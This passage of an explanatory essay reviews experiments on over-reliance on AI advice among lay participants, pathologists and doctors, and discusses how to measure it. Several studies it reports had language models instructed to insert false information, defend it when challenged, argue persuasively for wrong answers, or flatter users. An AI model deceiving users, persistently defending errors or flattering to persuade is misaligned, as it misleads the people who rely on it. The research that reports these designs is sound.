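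The simulated advisers in this experiment gave an answer and a confidence rating but no reasons. A language model gives reasons for its answer, which may well lead people to shift their own answers further toward it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing an adviser's accuracy is not enough to make people use its advice well, but weaker evidence about how much people underuse chatbots.

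### Sixty-seven changes of mind

Rosbach and colleagues applied several of these measures to experts. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI system's figure on the screen, for a total of 560 assisted assessments. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

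In 67 of the 560 assessments, the expert switched from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38.

The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The over-reliance rate would be higher, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled the expert. Relative self-reliance is calculated only from cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the paper does not report how many there were. If there were 100, the experts kept their correct answer in 62% of them; if there were 200, they did so in 81%. A buyer who sees a 7% rate in a sales document therefore needs to know which cases it was calculated from.

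Bad reversals outnumbered good ones by nine, yet the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. This can happen because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it crosses the cutoff. If the true value is 30%, an expert who moves from 45% to 32% becomes much more accurate without crossing it, while a slip from 26% to 24% adds little error but does cross it. The crossings matter more to a laboratory deciding whether a sample is fit for the test.

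Some of the 67 reversals might have happened without AI. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and no expert did a second round unaided, so the study cannot separate the influence of the advice from the ordinary variation in an expert's estimates over two weeks.

Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Bad reversals were equally frequent with and without it (19 in 280 each). When they occurred, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases on each side and a wide spread in both, this difference could easily be chance, and the researchers present it only as description.

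There is firmer evidence that hurried experts moved further towards the AI. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of weight of advice that divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left between her answer and the advice. The result always lies between zero and one, but it doesn't distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. With a first estimate of 20 and advice of 40, someone who ends at 25 scores 0.25, and so does someone who ends at 10. Ordinary variation between the two sessions also raises the figure, so comparing the experts' 0.48 and 0.54 with the 0.36 from Milan doesn't show that pathologists are more easily swayed than people watching dots.

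The experts relied on the AI more when its estimate was better than their own. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. That gap probably overstates how well they judged the advice a little, because a first estimate that was far off by bad luck would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers point out that this protects them from its errors but may also make them miss some of its good advice.

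### Asking people how much they trust it

A questionnaire is much cheaper than measuring behaviour, but people's answers are a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and their willingness to rely on it, then made decisions with its advice. The correlation between the ratings and following the advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. They accounted for only 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations.

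Even if the ratings correlated perfectly with how often someone follows advice, they would not show whether the counsellor follows it when she should, which is what her office needs to know. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Twenty of the experiments also collected subjective ratings, which is a sensible use of a questionnaire because the ratings can help explain behaviour measured separately.

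### When more acceptance looks like better judgement

Acceptance rates are the easiest figures for a software company to collect, and they are easy to mistake for a sign of quality. The counsellor accepts 84 of the assistant's 100 answers. A colleague who accepted 84 of the 100 at random would accept about 67 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Even if she corrected two of the three wrong answers she rejected, she would get 69 right, one fewer than the counsellor gets right with no assistant.

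Combined scores can mislead in the same way. Some researchers measure appropriate reliance by adding the number of right answers people follow to the number of wrong answers they reject. Imagine a user who receives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. She follows 60 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so her score is 68. The company then rewrites the answers in a warmer tone, and she rejects half as many of each kind. She now follows 70 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, which raises her score to 74. The company can report that appropriate reliance has improved, even though her over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers she follows, has risen from 60% to 80%.

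Something like this may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

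Schemmer's two measures reveal such trade-offs if researchers report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), right advice corrected people more often when the explanation included example cases than when it only pointed to the features behind the prediction. But people who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, which a report of the corrections alone would have missed. That drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to almost 25%.

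### When the assistant gets better

Suppose an update takes the assistant from 80 right answers in 100 to 95. The counsellor notices that it is hardly ever wrong and stops looking things up, as the older research on automation suggests she would. Before the update she followed 8 of its 20 wrong answers, and now she follows 4 of 5. Her over-reliance rate has doubled from 40% to 80%, even though she accepts half as many wrong answers.

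This is an improvement for the people she advises. But the assistant could get worse again, perhaps because plans move their drugs to new tiers in January and it still has last year's lists. If its accuracy fell to 70% and she kept her new habits, she would follow 24 wrong answers in every 100 it gave, compared with 12 under her old habits. Both figures are therefore worth tracking, since the number of wrong answers she accepts reflects the harm being done now, and the share of wrong answers she accepts indicates how much harm could follow if the assistant got worse.

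Raees and Papangelis note that people using a very accurate system can perform well just by following its advice. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that they could catch a mistake. Experiments are needed to measure how much less people check a language model as it improves.

Higher accuracy also makes the over-reliance rate harder to measure, because only wrong answers count towards it. The counsellor's original 40% comes from 20 cases, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. An estimate from five cases would be close to useless. At 95% accuracy, it takes 1,000 decisions to collect 50 errors, which is the main reason researchers plant errors instead of waiting for them.

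### Signs in the log

Every rate described so far requires knowing the right answer, and most also require the user's first answer. In everyday use, an office will usually have neither, though it may have a record of what people clicked.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for warning signs in such records. Their 77 participants used a version of GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers had told the model to include false information, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend it if challenged. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers scored each participant by how far the false information affected the finished work, cut the logs into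 stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and had software group similar stretches together. Five patterns went with high or low over-reliance:

| What the log showed | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting (article, trip) | No distinctive pattern | Reading the task page before turning to the model |
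| Consulting (ranking) | Going back to the model for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking alone |
| Editing (article) | Fast scrolling, then one long paste | Small changes at particular places |
| Hesitating (ranking) | A long pause, then follow-up questions to the model | No distinctive pattern |

The hesitation is the surprising one, because pausing to question an answer looks like diligence. One participant described arguing with the model about a ranking until it convinced them. These people seem to have sensed that something was wrong and then taken their doubts to the model that had made the error. The researchers had instructed the model not to back down, which made this worse, but asking the same assistant again is a weak check even without that instruction. The pattern appeared in only nine people.

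These patterns are not ready to be used to warn of over-reliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts it, and most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks. The analysis also gave each stretch of log the participant's score for the whole task, so it cannot show when somebody went wrong. Heavy pasting may simply mean that a person is short of time, or that the answer was good. If the counsellor's office saw heavy pasting in her logs, it would be reasonable to check a sample of her answers against the insurers' drug lists.

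## Testing reliance by planting wrong answers

Researchers can decide in advance when an assistant will be wrong, instead of waiting for an accurate one to make mistakes. They can then separate the effect of its advice from the difficulty of the questions.

The counsellor's office could do the same. It would take 50 drugs whose tiers it already knows, let a computer pick 25 at random, and have the assistant name the wrong tier for those and the right tier for the rest. Because the split is random, the two sets should be about equally hard. If the counsellor scored 95% where the assistant was right and 40% where it was wrong, most of that gap would come from the advice. Testing her on some extra drugs without the assistant would show how well she does alone. The office should run the test in a training session, where no client depends on the answers, and tell staff afterwards which of the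 assistant's answers were wrong.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments behind the term "cognitive surrender" used this method. For their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles each, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

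Most participants had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chat and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 had access to it and got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%.

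The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chat's influence. The chat's wrong answers were ones people tend to give unaided, so some participants had presumably made the same mistake before consulting it. The experiment did not collect first answers, so we can't tell how many did. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure. With a wrong assistant available, people solved nearly a third fewer puzzles than they otherwise would have, even though they opened it only about half the time.

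Access to the chat also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chat were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as sure after wrong advice as after right advice.

### Hurry, payment and feedback

Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often in Shaw and Nave's experiment with 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Participants followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the countdown and 74.6% without it. The countdown did cut accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6%, on the one puzzle that everyone attempted without the chat. If people turn to an assistant because they lack time, the countdown should have made them less critical of it.

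Under time pressure, people who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People under time pressure who worked alone solved 32.6%. The comparison is rough because people chose how often to use the chat, but it suggests that a good assistant can relieve cognitive limits by making up for much of the time a person lacks.

In the last experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chat, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still followed 58% of the wrong answers. The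 experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback helped, because the same people got both.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Wrong advice did less damage to people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and to people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking). In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. Part of their advantage may therefore come from trying the puzzle themselves.

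### How accurate the assistant has to be

These figures make it possible to estimate how often an assistant must be right before access to it does more good than harm. Let p be the share of puzzles on which it is right. In the first experiment, average accuracy with access would be:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This equals the unaided score of 45.8 when p = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5), or about 0.36. Access to the assistant therefore helps on these puzzles if it is right more than about 36% of the time. The chat in the experiment was deliberately unreliable and right about half the time, but it still raised the average score to roughly 51%.

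The same sum for the last experiment gives different answers for the two groups:

| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Last experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Last experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even accuracy was higher for people with payment and feedback, mainly because they did much better alone and had more to lose. With a chat that was right half the time, they scored 63.3%, no better than without it. The counsellor is in a similar position. She gets 70% right from memory, 95% when the assistant is right and 40% when it is wrong, so she needs an assistant that is right at least 55% of the time.

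The calculation assumes that people would treat the advice the same way however accurate the assistant was, but they would probably use a very good assistant more often and question it less. They would then gain more from its right answers and lose more from its wrong ones. It also assumes that the assistant's mistakes are as tempting as the ones in the experiment and no more likely on hard puzzles than on easy ones. If a real assistant fails mostly on questions its users would also get wrong, its errors do less damage and the break-even accuracy is lower. Finally, the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, but an assistant that is right 80% of the time could still do harm overall if it was wrong about the one drug the retiree cannot do without.

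When the chat is highly accurate, people lose more on these puzzles by relying on it too little than by relying on it too much. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, they would have scored about 69%. They would have scored 95% by copying its answer every time.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't solve a problem may do best to leave it unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

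The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented one. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but when asked what she drives, the model named a Fiat 500 in one reply and an Alfa Romeo in another.

In Study 1, people in the AI group could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later studies used stored replies from the model. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants had asked for it.

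| Study | People | Payment | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
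| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost never abstained, and having to ask for the advice made little difference. Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 30 for people working alone and 76 for people with AI, although those with AI were correct about a third as often. With payment, the averages were 38 and 74.

Under the payment rule, abstaining less often would cost participants money. In Study 3, the average paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

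Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction for Studies 2 to 4 that payment would make people abstain more and that AI advice would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, for example, payment raised abstention by nine percentage points without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Payment did make people more careful with the advice. In Study 3, paid participants asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and in all three studies paid participants with AI got more answers right than unpaid ones.

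The drop in correct answers is harder to interpret than the drop in abstention, because the marking was generous to vague answers. The researchers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so someone guessing alone could score a point that someone copying the AI's "Fiat 500" would miss. They also accepted green, brown or blue for a cartoon turtle. Some of the right answers people gave without AI were therefore lucky guesses, and the drop in correct answers may overstate how much real knowledge the AI displaced.

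The stored replies were not all wrong either. One of the 18 correctly gave the turtle as green. Another gave the football kit as white with blue trim. The real kit is white and red, but the researchers accepted "white", so this reply may have been marked correct. Copying every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly they marked the kit. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have got by copying nearly every reply.

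The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a person who believes the AI's answer thinks she knows it, so she has no reason to say she doesn't. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether people answered even when they doubted the advice.

### Learning that an adviser is often wrong

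Participants in the film experiments never found out that the advice was bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people can discover this for themselves. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

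The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Half right | Never right |
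|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People did learn to discount a bad adviser, but only if the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be chance.)

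The learning was incomplete. In Experiment 1, 61% of people switched to the answer of an adviser that had just misled them four times. They felt least sure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, the questions had only two options, so anyone who had noticed the pattern could have guessed well by choosing the answer the adviser opposed.

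Experiment 3 made it harder for the adviser to persuade people. The last question was now the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong option. Among people who received feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong before persuaded only 21%, which is not reliably more than chance.

In the same experiment, an adviser with a perfect record did more harm, talking 67% of people out of a correct answer they were almost certain of. Other participants saw the same wrong answer in a single line, with no conversation, and only 25% of them switched when the source had an equally perfect record. Much of the effect therefore came from the adviser's arguments. Advisers were also more persuasive when they flattered people early in a conversation, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so they cannot say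 it was the cause.

People sometimes noticed that an adviser was poor without acting on it. After Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, participants said the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one, yet they had followed both equally in the last conversation. Participants were also bad at guessing why an adviser was wrong. Even those who got feedback rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

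Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Each adviser, AI or human, had a record of being right either always or half the time. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. This doesn't show that people would trust an assistant over a good counsellor, because the human advisers were other participants who often knew little about the questions and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's.

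People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Need for cognition did predict resistance, as it had with the puzzles. People who were confident and right were harder to mislead than people who were unsure, but confidence is a poor guide, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

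### From planted errors to everyday questions

The experiments used trick puzzles and questions about the colour of cartoon turtles. The retiree, by contrast, cares about the answer, can ask the insurer, and has an assistant that is unlikely to be wrong half the time. Each of these differences affects how far the results apply to her.

Her higher stakes should make her more careful. Jones and colleagues did not pay for accuracy, but in the experiments that did, a few cents made people reject more bad advice. Nobody can tell from these studies how much more careful the risk of a $600 mistake would make her. But she will also get much less feedback. Participants learned within seconds whether they had been right, while she may not learn until March that her cardiologist is out of network, and may never learn that another plan would have been cheaper.

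The planted error rates matter most. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether abstention collapses as much when the AI is usually right. People tend to check a reliable machine less, so the retiree may accept a larger share of her assistant's mistakes than these participants did, though she would meet far fewer of them. The adviser in Experiment 3 that was right four times and then wrong is the closest match to her situation. It misled two-thirds of the people who had seen its record confirmed, but it was trying to persuade them, whereas an assistant that is simply mistaken may drop its answer when she objects.

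The models in these experiments are no longer the best available, but in most of the experiments the researchers controlled what the model said, so its own ability hardly affected the error rate. Newer models make different mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three stronger models in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right about the rest. Newer models may also defend a mistake more consistently. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used first, sometimes gave in to participants who argued back, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. By then the researchers had removed some of the positions that were hardest to defend, but they think the change of model explains part of the difference.

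A more basic objection is that participants may have been reasonable to follow the advice, because whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knew at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But someone who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* has good reason to think that an AI knows more about it than she does, and she could not know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail.

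This objection is weaker for the puzzles, because anyone can check that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10. It is weakest where people had already learned that their adviser kept making mistakes. The clearest evidence of over-reliance in these experiments is therefore that people followed 58% of wrong answers despite payment and feedback, and that 61% of people switched after four bad conversations. People also almost stopped saying "I don't know", which is a larger effect but less clearly a failure of judgement.

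### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything?

Shaw and Nave present their experiments as evidence for a new theory of thinking. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In cognitive offloading, the person keeps deliberating while using the AI's output. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer as her own with hardly any thought. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be a good policy when the AI is better than she is.

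They argue that surrender is broader than automation bias, because automation bias concerns particular errors, while surrender means a person has stopped deliberating. But their experiments inferred surrender from participants' answers and did not observe deliberation directly. When participants opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they followed it in 73.2% of cases across the studies, which counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

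Under this count, someone has surrendered if she thinks hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrives at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then finds that the chat agrees. Someone who accepts a right answer without reading the puzzle is not counted, although she fits the definition of surrender much better.

The researchers reasoned that if people followed the chat only because they thought it was accurate, seeing it fail should make them follow it less. In their one test of this, the rejection rate roughly doubled, although the group that saw the chat fail was also earning money for right answers. This suggests that much of what the researchers call surrender was ordinary trust in a source that seemed reliable. People may have kept accepting some wrong answers because of surrender, or because they were slow to learn over just seven puzzles.

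The experiments measured the familiar error of commission, now made with an assistant that explains itself. The over-reliance rate describes this error well enough for a buyer or a designer. "Cognitive surrender" is still a useful name for accepting an answer without thinking. It includes accepting right answers, which automation bias does not cover and which may matter for keeping a skill. To show that cognitive surrender is happening, researchers would need some record of the person's thinking, such as a first answer, the time spent on each puzzle or an explanation in the person's own words.

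## Testing reliance among professionals

Most participants in the planted-error experiments had no special knowledge of the questions and little to lose by a wrong answer. Doctors, by contrast, have years of training and are responsible for their patients. Medicine is the best profession in which to test whether training or responsibility protects people from over-reliance, because it has the best trials of language models. Some pathologists gave up correct estimates to agree with an AI system, which suggests that expertise does not protect people completely, though that system gave them only a percentage, with no reasons.

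### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. These errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

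*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for the quality of their reasoning, while doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. Doctors could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

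The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, and the advice had errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. It may have been smaller, because a doctor who spots one error might discount good advice too.

That gap reflects both the harm done by the errors and the lack of the good advice that the comparison group received. A third group working without AI would have separated the two. The trial also does not show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. The same is true of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial with 60 doctors who had all trained in AI. The planted errors do show that doctors can still be misled after 20 hours of training.

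A follow-up trial suggests that trained doctors can catch more errors than they usually do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three other language models. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14. Because they got both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

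Long experience seems to protect professionals only partly from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Three in ten is a high error rate for a medical product, so the study is better evidence of how wrong suggestions affect radiologists than of how often they would occur.

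### A good adviser that hardly helped

Hospital AI assistants contain no deliberately planted errors, and the models often outscore doctors on written cases, so one would expect doctors to gain a lot from them.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine an hour each to work through up to six vignettes. Twenty-six were fully qualified specialists and 24 were still in specialist training. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside the usual references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a later review, calls the results sobering for supporters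 of human–AI collaboration.

In 2025 the same group published a trial on management, or deciding what to do next for a patient, such as whether to operate now or order another scan. Among the 92 doctors, those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, and some of the gain may have come from the extra time. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, point out that even in this trial the doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

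One explanation for the 2024 result was that the doctors did not know how to prompt a language model. If so, a better-designed assistant should help them more.

### First opinion or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried such a design in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They tested 70 US doctors on the vignettes from Goh's diagnostic trial, using the same marking scheme. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a collaborator: it was to analyse the case itself, set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the chat with the case, and could then revise them.

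Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient.

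The unaided score of 75% came from the first drafts of the doctors who got the AI afterward. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. They may also have put less work into their first drafts if they knew help was coming.

After doctors got a second opinion from the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or about 8% of the total.

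The advantage of seeing the AI first may not always hold. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a separate study in which doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Deferring would have raised scores in Everett's trial, where the AI was better than the doctors. But the trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

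The model's second opinion was not independent of the doctor's, even though Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. They then checked 58 cases. When the model was given the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it answered first, its list fully matched a doctor's initial three in 3% of cases. A doctor who takes agreement as confirmation may thus be seeing her own answer repeated. Nearly all the participants said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident. A doctor who wants an independent opinion would do better to send the case alone and share her answer only after she has the model's.

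Everett and colleagues credit the tailored instructions for their better results than the 2024 trial, since the unaided doctors and the AI alone scored about the same in both. This is plausible but untested, because no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Also, only 8% of their doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

### Why the pair does not beat the AI

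Doctors with an AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of these trials, and in a much larger study they fell well short of it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 doctors from 98 institutions write treatment plans for patients with complicated lung cancer (*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*). Each doctor wrote three plans unaided, three with a searchable medical reference, and three with an assistant that drew on the same reference. Out of 100, the plans scored 53 unaided, 61 with the reference and 66 with the assistant. The assistant's plans scored 19 points higher than those doctors wrote with its help. The score measures how fully a plan covers what an expert panel wanted to see, not how patients fared. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the assistant.

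To compare the studies, we can divide what doctors gained from the AI by how far it was ahead of them at the start:

Share of the lead captured = (doctors with AI − doctors without) ÷ (AI alone − doctors without)

| Study | Doctors' gain with AI (points) | AI's lead over unaided doctors (points) | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| Lung cancer plans | 12.9 | 32 | 40% |
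| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 6.8 | 12 | 57% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 9.9 | 12 | 83% |

These percentages are rough. The 16-point lead in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. In Everett's trial, the score for the AI alone comes from 30 answers. The scoring also treated the first three of the AI's seven suggested next steps as its choices, although the AI had not ranked them.

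To beat the AI, doctors would have to make up more than 100% of its lead over them. They would have to keep nearly everything it gets right and also correct some of its mistakes. Both are hard for a doctor who performs worse than the AI, because she is likely to underuse its good advice, as people did in the moving-dots experiment, and to miss many of its mistakes.

The format of the trials adds to the difficulty. In practice, a doctor talks to the patient, examines him and decides which tests to order. In a vignette, someone else has already done this and written down the findings that matter, so the trial compares the doctor with the model on the part of the job that best suits the model. The doctor cannot notice, for example, that the patient is vague about whether he takes his tablets. Everett and colleagues add that models may have a further advantage because the text they learn from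 includes many such vignettes.

The marking may also favour the models. In the diagnostic trials, doctors got points for listing plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A model writes all this out in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out what seems obvious to her. Length cannot fully explain the models' scores, though, because in the lung cancer study the assistant's plans were shorter than the doctors'.

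A clinic that replaced its doctors with the model would not necessarily get the model's score, because someone would still have to gather the patient information to enter.

### Alerts instead of answers

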